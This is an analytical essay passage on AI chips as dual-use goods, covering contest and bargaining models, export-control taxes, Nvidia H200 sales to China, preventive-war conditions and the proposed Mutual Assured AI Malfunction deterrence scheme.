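Spending also depends on what options the lagging state has. In the contest model, it can accept a 9% chance of winning and save its money. A state that relies on deterrence may not have that option, because its arms no longer prevent an attack below a certain level. Bono's defender can't attack, but it can improve its position by sharing information with others. States do all of these things at once, so the economist's choice of model determines much of the forecast.

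## What changes when AI is both a civilian and a military good?

The simplest guns-and-butter model assumes that buying butter adds nothing to a state's military strength, and that selling butter abroad does not strengthen the buyer's army. Neither assumption fits AI, because the same chips can run a shop's customer service or an army's planning software, and the seller has little control over how the buyer uses them.

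In the ratio contest described earlier, suppose the prize V is 100 and decisiveness m is 1. The leader has an effectiveness of 2 and its rival 1, so the leader's chance of winning, p, is two-thirds. Each side spends Vp(1 − p), or 22.2. The leader's net payoff is Vp − Vp(1 − p) = Vp², or 44.4. Suppose the leader's companies then sell the rival AI chips that raise its effectiveness to 1.5. The leader's chance of winning falls to 57%, each side spends 24.5, and the leader's net payoff falls to 32.7. The sale benefits the leader only if it earns the leader more than this loss of 11.8 (calculated before rounding).

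This threshold is proportional to the prize. If the prize is worth 10, the sale has to earn only 1.18. The same chips can therefore be worth exporting to one country but not to another, even if both would put them to the same military use.

The rival's net payoff rises from 11.1 to 18.4, so it would pay up to 7.3 for the chips' military value. The leader loses 11.8, which is 4.5 more than the rival gains, because both sides now buy more arms. A sale can leave both countries better off only if the chips also create at least 4.5 of civilian value. A chip company has no reason to check this, because it gains from any price above its costs while its whole country bears the loss. The government therefore has a reason to intervene.

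### Butter that can become guns

Dual use also complicates a state's choice between military and civilian spending. Suppose a state spends 10 on arms while its companies spend 20 on data centres, and half of that computing capacity could do military work in a war. The defence budget is 10, but the state's military potential is about 20. If the companies double their data centres, the potential rises to about 30 while the defence budget stays the same, so an agreement to cap defence budgets would not prevent the increase. A rival might respond by arming, even though nobody built the data centres for military reasons.

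Governments have long restricted goods that, like AI, have both civilian and military uses. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) mentions a Chinese decree of 1076 that banned exports of saltpetre and sulphur, the ingredients of gunpowder, to two neighbouring states. It also describes similar $2 magnets in the radar of an F-35 fighter and the seats of a Tesla. The European Union's customs list of dual-use goods has grown from about 600 product codes to 1,200. The listed categories covered 25% of world trade in 2007 and 45% in 2023, though most of these goods never reach an army.

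Export controls first covered items with clear military uses. CNAS (2023) points out that today's critical technologies more often come from the commercial sector, which makes them harder to regulate.

### Would a leader share its technology?

In the worked case, the prize stayed at 100 whatever the leader sold. But a rival with better technology also produces more, and in many models that output is part of what the two sides fight over. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this larger prize can make a leader willing to help its rival.

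Their model has two countries with equal amounts of labour. The leader is more productive than the laggard at making both guns and butter, so its technology is dual-use. First, the leader decides whether to offer its technology and the laggard decides whether to accept. Then each country divides its resources between guns and butter. With some fixed probability there is peace, and each country keeps its own butter. Otherwise all the butter goes into a pool, which they divide in proportion to their guns.

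Suppose conflict is certain, and the leader can produce 100 while the laggard can produce 50. Each country in the model then buys 37.5 of guns, leaving 75 of butter, which they split equally. If the leader shares all its technology, the laggard can also produce 100. Each country then buys 50 of guns, and they split 100 of butter. The leader ends up with 50 of butter instead of 37.5, even though both countries are more heavily armed.

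The result changes if the laggard can produce only 10. It then makes no butter and puts everything into guns to win a share of the leader's butter. The leader puts about 23 into guns and ends up with 54 units of butter. Sharing its technology would cut this to 50, so the leader refuses.

How far behind the laggard must be before the leader refuses depends on the chance of conflict and on how much of the technology the laggard can absorb. These thresholds follow from the model's formulas when the leader can produce 100:

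| Chance of conflict | Laggard's output after a transfer | Leader refuses if the laggard starts below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 12.5 |
| 100% | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 100 | 5 |

If conflict is certain and the laggard could reach only a third of the leader's level, the leader always refuses to help. Camacho and colleagues call this a low-technology trap, because leaders refuse to help the countries furthest behind.

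In this model, the laggard always accepts dual-use technology, but it may refuse technology that improves only civilian production, because accepting it would lead the laggard to arm less and the leader to arm more. The leader is always willing to offer this civilian-only technology. If a seller could confine AI chips to civilian work, the buyer might therefore refuse them.

Ordinary trade can cause a similar problem. Camacho and colleagues describe earlier work by Garfinkel and others in which countries trade before they arm. Poorer countries put more of their gains from trade into weapons, so a sufficiently rich country can do better by not trading with them.

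Taken literally, the model implies that a leader should share technology with almost every country, since hardly any country puts all its output into guns. It also implies that, if conflict were certain, a leader should always share with a rival that has more than three times its labour, because the leader could then live off the rival's butter. China has about four times the population of the United States, so by this logic the United States should share its technology with China if conflict were certain. I doubt any US policymaker would accept that.

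The more favourable results depend on the assumption that each extra unit of resources produces the same amount of butter. If returns diminish, a laggard that makes both guns and butter will still use much of any improvement in its technology to make more guns. If they diminish strongly, the leader can lose from any such improvement. Camacho and colleagues do not estimate how quickly returns diminish, so their model isn't enough to decide whether the United States should share AI technology with China.

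They test some of its predictions using patents that inventors from one country took out in another between 1995 and 2018. They use sanctions as a proxy for the risk of conflict. When there were sanctions between a leader and a laggard, a doubling of the technological gap was associated with about 6% fewer of these patents. A doubling of the laggard's own patents, a measure of its ability to absorb technology, was associated with about 17% more.

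Both results fit the model, but patents are a poor measure of what governments block. A company may not file a patent in a country where few firms could copy its invention, regardless of its government's views. The data also do not separate dual-use technology from other technology. When the comparison covers only the top and bottom quarters of countries by patents, the effect of the laggard's ability to absorb technology is no longer statistically significant.

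### When the buyer restricts trade

Blanken and Lepore (2024), in *Trade Policy for Dual-Use Technology*, study trade restrictions by the buyer, whereas debates about AI chips usually assume that the buyer wants more chips than the seller's government will allow. In their model, two countries contest some resources but not others, and trade a private good that also helps to produce military force. Blanken and Lepore derive the conditions under which the importing country restricts this trade with a combination of a quota and a subsidy. In some equilibria, the exporting country subsidises the good.

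A country might turn down useful imports because it fears depending on them. In the worked case, suppose the rival could reach an effectiveness of 1.5 with imported chips, or 1.3 with chips it makes itself. If it relies on imports and the leader cuts them off, its effectiveness falls back to 1. Its net payoff is 18.4 with imports, 15.5 with its own chips and 11.1 after a cut-off. It should choose its own chips, even though they are less effective, if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 39%.

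This would also give the exporter a reason to subsidise its chips, since cheap imports discourage the buyer from building its own industry. The exporter would be paying partly for the ability to cut the buyer off later.

China has recently behaved rather like this importer. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). Washington had already approved sales (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* (The Information) cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

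The following month, China let in a limited number of H200s under case-by-case import licences. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) links this to China's drive for semiconductor independence and argues that domestic chips had already taken much of the market.

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in the third quarter but had stopped shipping them by November. A model in which only the exporter makes decisions would have predicted much larger sales.

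### How heavily should a state tax its exports?

Camacho and colleagues let a leader choose only between sharing and refusing. Alekseev and Lin ask what tax a government should put on each export. In their model, each country has companies, households, a defence department and a government that sets trade taxes and the defence budget. The government cares about household consumption and about the ratio of its military strength to its rival's.

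A tax on chip exports makes the rival's weapons more expensive, so its defence budget buys less. But some of those chips come back inside imported phones and computers, so the tax also raises prices at home. The security part of the best export tax weighs these two effects against each other:

t = (WK − D)/e

Here t is the tax as a share of the price including tax. K is military centrality, the share of each dollar of exports that ends up with the foreign military, directly or through other companies' products. D is distortion centrality, the share that returns to the exporting country inside its imports. The elasticity e measures how easily foreign buyers can replace the good.

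In the simplest version, W, the weight on security, equals the exporter's defence spending divided by its rival's. Only the ratio of the two forces matters, so making the rival's arms 1% more expensive is worth as much to the exporter as adding 1% to its own defence budget.

To illustrate the formula, Alekseev and Lin suppose that 20 cents of each dollar of American chip exports go to the Chinese military and 10 cents return to the United States inside electronics. The best security tax, as a percentage of the price before tax, then depends on W and e:

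| Weight on security (W) | Chips hard to replace (e = 2) | Chips easy to replace (e = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% |

A country with market power would add a markup to these rates, as it would even without a rival. None of the rates comes close to a ban. Alekseev and Lin show that if a government can only ban a good or leave it alone, a ban can be the second-best choice, but only if the ideal tax is high enough. For the tax to be that high, chips would have to be much more important to the Chinese military than in this example, or much harder to replace.

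CSIS's *Economic Warfare and Military Power* gives similar advice without the algebra, recommending restrictions on inputs that an adversary can't easily replace. It also considers how quickly the adversary can adjust. The formula has only one elasticity, so it can't distinguish a product that takes a year to replace from one that takes ten years.

Alekseev and Lin trace American defence contracts through their supply chains to find out which goods matter most. They then divide each good's military centrality by its elasticity, and aluminium powders rank highest, followed by warships and tanks. If W is 1 and there is no markup, the formula gives a tax of almost 200% on aluminium powder and 40% on certain aircraft engine parts.

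This measure predicts which goods are on the EU's dual-use list much better than direct sales to the military do. Alekseev and Lin report that it explains 85% of the variation, compared with 35% for direct sales, but these figures seem to be for averages over groups of goods. Individual goods are harder to predict, and even those with the highest scores have only about a 50% chance of being on the list.

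Alekseev and Lin rank semiconductors around the 74th percentile, well below radio electronics at the 95th, although the EU's list of critical battlefield goods puts semiconductors in a higher tier. They explain that armies can often use civilian chips and can easily stockpile them. They acknowledge that Nvidia's AI chips might be a chokepoint for innovation even if they are not one for weapons production, but their data end too early to test this. The data also cover American military purchases, and the semiconductor category combines the most advanced AI chips with the cheap chips used in washing machines.

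### How much is winning worth?

Alekseev and Lin also fit a larger version of the model to a possible conflict between the United States and China. This requires a value for decisiveness, and in 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no estimates of it. Alekseev and Lin infer it from how Western military spending responded to the Eastern bloc's over about seventy years, and get roughly 0.5. At that value, a small edge in military strength changes the odds only slightly. However, the estimate comes from a single historical case, and a simple time trend already explains most of the spending series.

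They then calculate that the prize must be worth 2.5 times annual American GDP to justify what the United States actually spent on defence in 2018. Without existing stockpiles of weapons in the calculation, the figure falls to 0.36 times GDP. Both figures rest on the strong assumption that the American government chose its budget to get the best result in this model.

Even so, we can use them to compare the money from chip sales with the possible military cost. In the worked case with m = 0.5, a 1% rise in the rival's effectiveness costs the leader about 0.26% of the prize. If American GDP is about $30 trillion, that is roughly $190 billion with the larger prize and $28 billion with the smaller one. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales would not cover the loss from even a 0.1% rise in China's military effectiveness.

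This makes the case for controls look very strong, but it assumes that the chips raise military effectiveness and leaves out what American and Chinese consumers gain from the trade. Because the revenue is small, the argument depends almost entirely on how much the chips help the Chinese military, which none of these models estimates.

A control that hurts China's economy does not necessarily hurt its military. In Alekseev and Lin's model, the best American export taxes improve the military ratio by 1.7% if the Chinese military keeps a fixed share of household income. If China can raise taxes to protect its forces, the improvement falls to 0.3%, and Chinese households bear more of the cost. Industrial policy that moves American resources into defence production improves the ratio by 11%, because most of what a military buys comes from its own country.

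### What the models leave out of chip controls

The United States has changed its controls on AI chips several times. It restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, it halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to meet the earlier limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. It later approved sales of the H200.

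A change in the weight on security could explain these reversals, but so could lobbying. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that computing thresholds are easy to renegotiate because nobody has settled what it means to turn AI into a weapon. Security policy can then become a contest over industrial interests.

The formal models also fix the level of technology for each good. Alekseev and Lin acknowledge that they leave out innovation. Critics expect controls to do the most harm through innovation, because a country that can't buy a product has a reason to invent its own.

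Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, test this with a 2007 American rule that restricted dual-use exports to China. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 before it took effect. Liu and colleagues compare Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with those that had imported only products from the 18 removed categories.

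The controls reduced trade. Affected companies' imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by about 90% relative to their earlier average, and imports from all countries fell by 55%. But these companies increased their research spending by 49% and applied for 41% more patents. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products increased their patent applications in related technologies by 361%.

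The comparison is good but imperfect. Officials removed products partly because they had less military use or because China could buy them elsewhere, so importers of those products may have differed in other ways. Patents are also a better measure of attempts at invention than of success, since a company can patent a new way to etch silicon and still be years from making a chip as good as Nvidia's.

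A ban can eventually leave the leader worse off if it provokes the rival into catch-up research. In the worked case with m = 1, suppose a ban holds the rival's effectiveness at 1 for a year, but the research then raises it to 1.6, whereas with imports it would have stayed at 1.5. The leader gains 11.8 in the first year and loses 1.8 in every later year, so its total losses exceed the first-year gain after about seven more years. A government should therefore favour the ban if it expects the contest to be decided within three years, but might not if it expects thirty years of rivalry.

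Evidence from the Cold War gives less support to both sides of the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a review of historical studies that found no "substantial evidence" that Western controls had much effect on Soviet technology, so they may have done little either to slow the Soviet Union or to speed it up.

Losing sales can also slow the seller's progress, because sales revenue funds research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a forecast that the 2025 restrictions would cost Nvidia $8 billion in one quarter. In the worked case, however, the leader's effectiveness would have to fall by a third, from 2 to 1.33, for a ban to leave it as badly off as the sale does. Nvidia's research matters to American power, but losing one market seems very unlikely to do that much damage.

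Smuggling is a more immediate problem. In Alekseev and Lin's model, it more than halves the effect of export taxes, even though sending goods through a third country doubles their cost. If smuggling gives the rival in the worked case half the improvement that legal imports would have, the rival's effectiveness is 1.25. A ban then saves the leader only 5.2, compared with 11.8 without smuggling, and the smugglers get the revenue.

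*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains why American export controls on chips are difficult to enforce. The controls depend on officials being able to check how buyers use chips after a sale and detect diversion through other countries. They also depend on restricted buyers being unable to get the same computing power by renting it or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves don't ensure any of these conditions. The paper mainly examines mechanisms built into the chips, which might help.

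Rented computing power is especially hard to represent in models of trade, because a Chinese company can use a data centre abroad without any chip crossing the Chinese border. James reports that the United States has licensed H200 chips for Chinese companies, thought to be up to 100,000 for each, and that most of each company's chips must stay outside the mainland.

Renting out chips may still be less dangerous than selling them. The country that hosts the data centre can cut off access in a crisis, and an army would hesitate to send its secrets there. But the renter can keep whatever it has already made with the chips, including trained models it has copied home.

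Chip controls may also have little effect on many military uses. Gupta and Reddie argue that adversaries can build dangerous systems with specialised data, efficient algorithms and widely available hardware. Controls on the best chips would then mainly affect large general-purpose models. In Alekseev and Lin's terms, the elasticity is high for a drone's targeting software, which makes the best tax low. The elasticity may be much lower for a frontier language model, so one tax on the same chip can't suit both uses.

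The United States doesn't seem to want to restrict only military uses of AI, even if it could tell them apart from civilian ones. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes the purpose of the controls as constraining adversaries' "military and commercial systems". If civilian AI raises military potential, slowing a rival's civilian economy is part of the benefit. Alekseev and Lin can represent this by giving little weight to foreign consumption, but if a government does so, its rival will probably do the same.

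Controls have since spread from chips to AI models. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts that an American framework of January 2025 was the first to cover the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. The government later withdrew the framework but kept the legal powers behind it. It then required Anthropic, by letter, to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreigner. Access to the more widely used model resumed on 1 July 2026, with tighter safeguards.

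A rule for all foreigners also affects allies, and Alekseev and Lin's results suggest that this could be harmful. Export taxes imposed by the United States alone have less effect than China's, but when American allies join in, the effect is three times China's. An ally that has lost access to American models has less reason to help enforce American controls on chips and more reason to build models of its own.

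## When does AI make war more attractive than a settlement?

Export controls let a state slow a rival down without fighting it. A government may consider force if it thinks its own controls have failed, or if it expects a rival's controls to leave it hopelessly behind. In either case, it could make a deal instead. In the basic bargaining example, the prize is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and each side loses 10 by fighting. Any split that gives each side between 40 and 60 is then better for both than war. AI can lead to war if it shrinks this range, or if it stops the states from finding it or keeping to a deal within it.

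Lindsay groups AI's possible effects under the four parts of the bargaining model: the power to win, the costs of war, what each side demands, and uncertainty about any of these. He argues that AI can affect all four in different ways, so its overall effect is indeterminate. But some of the changes are much more dangerous than others.

### Power, costs and demands

Suppose AI raises the first state's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, and both states know it. War is now worth 70 to the first state and 10 to the second, so they can agree on any split that gives the first state between 70 and 90. The first state would now rather fight than accept an old 50–50 settlement, so the second has to hand over at least another 20 to avoid war. Lindsay expects a rational state to make this concession, and therefore expects AI to lead to more coercion and less war. The example supports Lindsay's claim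 about coercion but not the claim about less war, because the range of acceptable splits is only as wide as it was before.

The cost of war does affect the width of the range. If machines replace soldiers on both sides and each side's cost falls to 2, the range shrinks to between 48 and 52. But AI can also make a state better at hurting its enemy. If the first state's cost falls to 2 and its drones raise the second state's cost to 30, the range widens, and the first state can get anything between 48 and 80. This makes a settlement easier to reach, though probably on worse terms for the second state.

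When the range is narrow, smaller mistakes about the chance of winning can lead to war, although a narrow range does not cause war by itself. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 and each believes it has a 55% chance of winning a war, so at least one of them is wrong. If war costs each side 10, each expects to get 45 from fighting, and both would accept an even split. If war costs each side only 2, each expects to get 53, and no split of 100 can give both of them that much.

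A larger prize has the same effect. Lindsay points out that if AI improves military power, states will also compete over chips, data and talent, and that the chipmaker TSMC might make Taiwan more important to the United States. If the prize in the example triples to 300 and war still costs each side 10, two states that each expect a 55% chance of winning will each demand 155, which is more than half the prize.

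AI could also give states less to fight over. Pruet and colleagues describe efforts to use AI to produce rare earth elements more efficiently and to find alternatives to them. A state that no longer needs a rival's minerals has one less reason to threaten that rival. Pruet and colleagues warn that this kind of independence can also slowly destabilise alliances.

### Strength and resolve that a rival cannot see

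A state that has become stronger can usually show its strength and demand a better deal. This doesn't work if revealing the capability destroys it. Suppose the first state's AI finds a flaw that would let it shut down its rival's air defences, raising its chance of winning from 50% to 80%. War is now worth 70 to it. The rival doesn't know about the flaw, still thinks the odds are even, and will concede at most 60. If the first state reveals the flaw, the rival will fix it and the odds will return to even. Either way, the first state can't get a deal worth 70, so it does best to attack.

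Lindsay gives this as one reason why deterrence is not very useful in cyber operations, which depend on hidden flaws. He notes that many plans for military AI also depend on speed, stealth and surprise. AI is hard to measure even when nobody hides it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that states can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two states could therefore go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

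AI might also reveal more information than it hides. Pruet and colleagues suggest that it could infer secrets from public information, and might even approximate what ministers said in private without a spy. This could correct false optimism, but a state that discovers its rival's weaknesses may become bolder.

AI may also make states less sure of their own forces. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI-assisted hacking would make it harder for a state to trust that a complex operation will work. He thinks this could be a mild force for peace if it affected both sides. In the example where war costs each side only 2, a settlement becomes possible again if both states lower their estimates of their chances of winning from 55% to 50%.

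Besides strength, a state has to judge how much its rival is willing to suffer. Suppose a state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is determined, and that a determined rival would send troops 80% of the time and a half-hearted one 20%. If the state sees troops arrive, it should raise its estimate to 80%. But if both kinds of rival would send drones, seeing drones arrive should leave its estimate at 50%. Lindsay says that automated forces "literally have no skin in the game", so the target has reason to doubt the attacker's resolve and may hold out longer.

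### Do robots make war more likely?

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, uses game theory to model a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It identifies three ways autonomous weapons could make war more likely: by improving an attacker's chances of success, reducing the economic costs of war, or increasing the political benefits of fighting.

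A small change in any of these can lead a state to attack if it is already close to doing so. In an invented example, conquest is worth 100, the chance of success is 40%, war costs 50, and fighting brings a political benefit of 5. Attacking is then worth 40 − 50 + 5 = −5, so the state does not attack. The total becomes +5 if the chance of success rises to 50%, the cost falls to 40, or the political benefit rises to 15. The dissertation says only that each effect would marginally increase the incentive for America's competitors to use force, and that none of the effects is guaranteed. A stronger incentive to attack need not lead to more wars, because the threatened country may make concessions first.

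The dissertation advises the United States to improve its own prospects of success and to make mobilisation cheaper, because this would make its commitment to defend the third country more credible. Making the fighting itself cheaper is a lower priority. But Lindsay also lists mobilisation among the costly signals that states use to prove they are serious, and a signal proves less when it costs less. A competitor would therefore learn less from seeing the United States mobilise, even though the lower cost would make the United States more likely to act.

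The dissertation also found that robotic technology made no significant difference to Russian public support for a military intervention. Moral arguments mattered most. This is some evidence against the idea that robots make war more popular, but it covers only one scenario in one country, and an autocratic government may not need much public support to start a war.

Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, also expects cheaper war to be more frequent, but less decisive. He compares it with an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight a simulated war and then kill the citizens a computer lists as casualties. Their war shows how much each side will endure, but not how strong its real forces are. A war between robot armies would instead show which side had better machines, but not which side cared more, so neither would have much reason to give in.

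When only one side has robots, the other will avoid large battles because it expects to lose them. It has to show instead that it can outlast an opponent that loses only equipment and can keep fighting without much political support at home. Gartzke therefore expects long, low-intensity wars. He also expects more attacks on civilians, because a side that can't hurt its enemy by destroying machines will look for other ways to hurt it.

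A study of Pakistan by Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh gives this last prediction some support. According to Lindsay, it found that militants subjected to drone attacks tended to carry out more terrorist attacks against civilians. But drones might have made it too dangerous for militants to gather for attacks on soldiers, which would have left civilians as the easier target. The drones had human pilots and the militants were not a state, so the study is weak evidence on whether two governments with robot armies would fight more often.

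Lindsay doubts that automated war will be cheap in practice. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones, and this has made the war of attrition worse. If AI raises the cost of war for everyone, the bargaining range widens, and the argument that robots make war more attractive to states no longer holds.

### The condition for a preventive attack

Two states that know each other's strength exactly can still end up at war if one of them expects to become much weaker. Suppose they dispute something that pays out over time, such as control of a shipping route. The present payout is worth 1 and all future payouts together are worth W. (W no longer means the weight on security, as it did in the formula for export taxes.) The declining state can win everything with probability p₁ if it fights now, or win the future payouts with probability p₂ if it fights later. War costs it c at either time. Attacking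 now is therefore worth:

p₁(1 + W) − c

If the state waits, the most its rival can offer today is the whole present payout, worth 1. Later, the rival only has to offer what the declining state could get by fighting at that point, which is p₂W − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most:

1 + p₂W − c

The state attacks if attacking is worth more than waiting. The cost c appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

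W(p₁ − p₂) > 1 − p₁

The left side is what the state loses in the future by waiting. The right side is the most it can gain today by accepting a deal instead of fighting. With W = 5 and p₁ = 0.5, the values before subtracting the cost of war are:

| Chance of winning later | Attacking now | Waiting, at best | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3 | 3.25 | Peace |
| 0.40 | 3 | 3 | Indifferent |
| 0.20 | 3 | 2 | Attack |

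This war is wasteful. If the rival could credibly promise the declining state half of the payout forever, the declining state would get 3 without fighting, and the rival would avoid its own costs of war. But the rival cannot make that promise credible, because of the commitment problem that Fearon described.

The declining state has much less reason to attack if the future matters less. With W = 1, it won't attack even if it expects its chance of winning to fall to 20%. A state that is already weak also has little to gain from attacking. If its chance of winning is now 10%, it won't attack with W = 5 even if it expects that chance to fall to zero. The most dangerous case is a state that is nearly equal to its rival but expects to fall far behind for a long time. Effective export controls could put a rival in this position.

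The calculation assumes that the cost of war, c, is low enough for the state to threaten war again later. If c is too high for that and the state expects to get nothing in the future, waiting is worth 1 and attacking is worth 3 − c. The state then attacks only if c is less than 2, which is a third of the prize's total value of 6.

### Gradual and abrupt gains

Pruet and colleagues describe two states, one leading in AI and the other permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity. The other state can try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. If AI improves gradually as a country puts more resources into it, the other state is worse off if it attacks and can tolerate the results of waiting. If AI improves abruptly and quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage, the other state has a much stronger reason to strike first.

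They do not derive this from a model, but the condition above explains it. Suppose the laggard's chance of winning will fall from 50% to 20%, and that the future is always worth five times the present. If the fall comes in one step, the leader would have to offer 2 today to prevent an attack, which is twice what is available. If it comes in six steps of 5 percentage points, an offer of 0.75 is enough at the first step, and smaller offers are enough after that. The laggard ends up just as weak, but fighting is never better for it than the best available deal.

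Pruet and colleagues define the two cases by how AI responds to resources, but the risk of attack depends on how fast the military balance changes over time. If a leader quickly builds ten times as many data centres, its military power could jump suddenly even if AI improves smoothly with resources. An abrupt breakthrough might take years to reach the armed forces.

They also mention "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily good in a few narrow areas, such as hacking. Whether a spike leads to an attack depends on which area it is in. In one of their examples, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Missile submarines are hard to destroy because they are hard to find, so this one improvement could frighten a nuclear state more than a broad but modest lead.

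A slow change is reassuring only if the laggard knows that it will be slow. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. The laggard applies the condition using the p₂ it expects, so it attacks if it expects 0.2, even if the true value is 0.45.

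Karl Mueller of RAND makes a similar point in the same collection, and advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. He recognises that this advice is hard to follow because AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate to attract investors.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

The United States and China, the states most likely to lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that these weapons will still protect a country whose rival has far better AI. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Before nuclear weapons, he says, a major war was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side tended to win. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by accepting a greater risk of nuclear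 war.

AI would remove this protection only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together beforehand. The rival could also add decoys, move its submarines into large lakes, or smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities.

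*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a state would have to gain from a successful first strike to make it worth attempting:

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the upfront cost. With I = 10 and D = 1,000, the gain would have to exceed 1,020 when π is 50%, 122 when it is 90%, and 20 when it is 99%. Small improvements near certainty therefore greatly reduce the gain needed to make a strike worthwhile. But if Fearon is right, a government could not know whether its chance of success was 90% or 99%, and its rival would be working to lower it.

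The paper contrasts this with a race for AGI, where it argues there is no credible threat of retaliation because the winner would dominate in every domain. That argument assumes that AGI can overcome nuclear weapons, which Fearon disputes.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident than Fearon that nuclear weapons will prevent war. They accept that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either power fighting a nuclear rival over apparently harmless research. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself at an accelerating rate. A crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories could also turn into war more easily during an AI race.

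### Deterrence by sabotage

A preventive attack can be more limited than a full-scale war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their view, the AI superpowers are already in this situation, because none would do nothing while a rival built a superintelligence that might dominate it or escape human control.

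Their ladder of escalation starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a model's training. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. A state could try to protect its data centres by burying them, but this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

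States have considered this kind of attack before. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both built large arsenals. These cases show that leaders may seriously consider a preventive attack and still decide against it when the stakes are very high.

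The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect, because a state could lose its cities after a failed nuclear first strike, while a state whose AI project is sabotaged might lose only the project. Suppose a project costs 10 and success is worth 100. The state will go ahead unless the chance of sabotage stopping it is above 90%. If success is worth 1,000, the chance has to be above 99%. If sabotage also brings 200 of damage to other targets, a chance above 30% is enough to deter the project worth 100. But threats to other targets are also the most likely to start a war.

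Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument for MAIM into three steps. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He takes the United States as the leader and China as the state that might sabotage it:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
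| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these three estimates gives about 25%, but the result is sensitive to small changes in them. It would be 51% if each estimate were 80%, and 12.5% if each were 50%. The second step leaves out the best outcome for deterrence, in which the United States never races because it expects sabotage, so China never has to attack.

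China would have to know when to act. Delaney thinks Chinese spies could follow American projects fairly well, but that it is much harder to predict what an unprecedented technology will do. Some influential people in China also doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for the final training run, that run may also become easier to hide.

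Even a rival with good intelligence has no obvious moment to attack, because an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a clear event. The leader can keep each step too small to provoke an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, so the leading companies may have crossed a plausible red line, the use of AI to speed up AI research. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would shoot.

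Fear of retaliation is a stronger objection. American leaders might treat a missile strike on a data centre as an attack on the country's economy and armed forces, and Delaney thinks fear of escalation could hold China back. Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates is a poor guide, because that country has no nuclear weapons. Limited sabotage is less likely than a missile strike to bring a nuclear response. Mueller adds that a threat to retaliate in kind may not stop a state that is losing the race, because it might gladly lose its own data centres to destroy its rival's more valuable ones.

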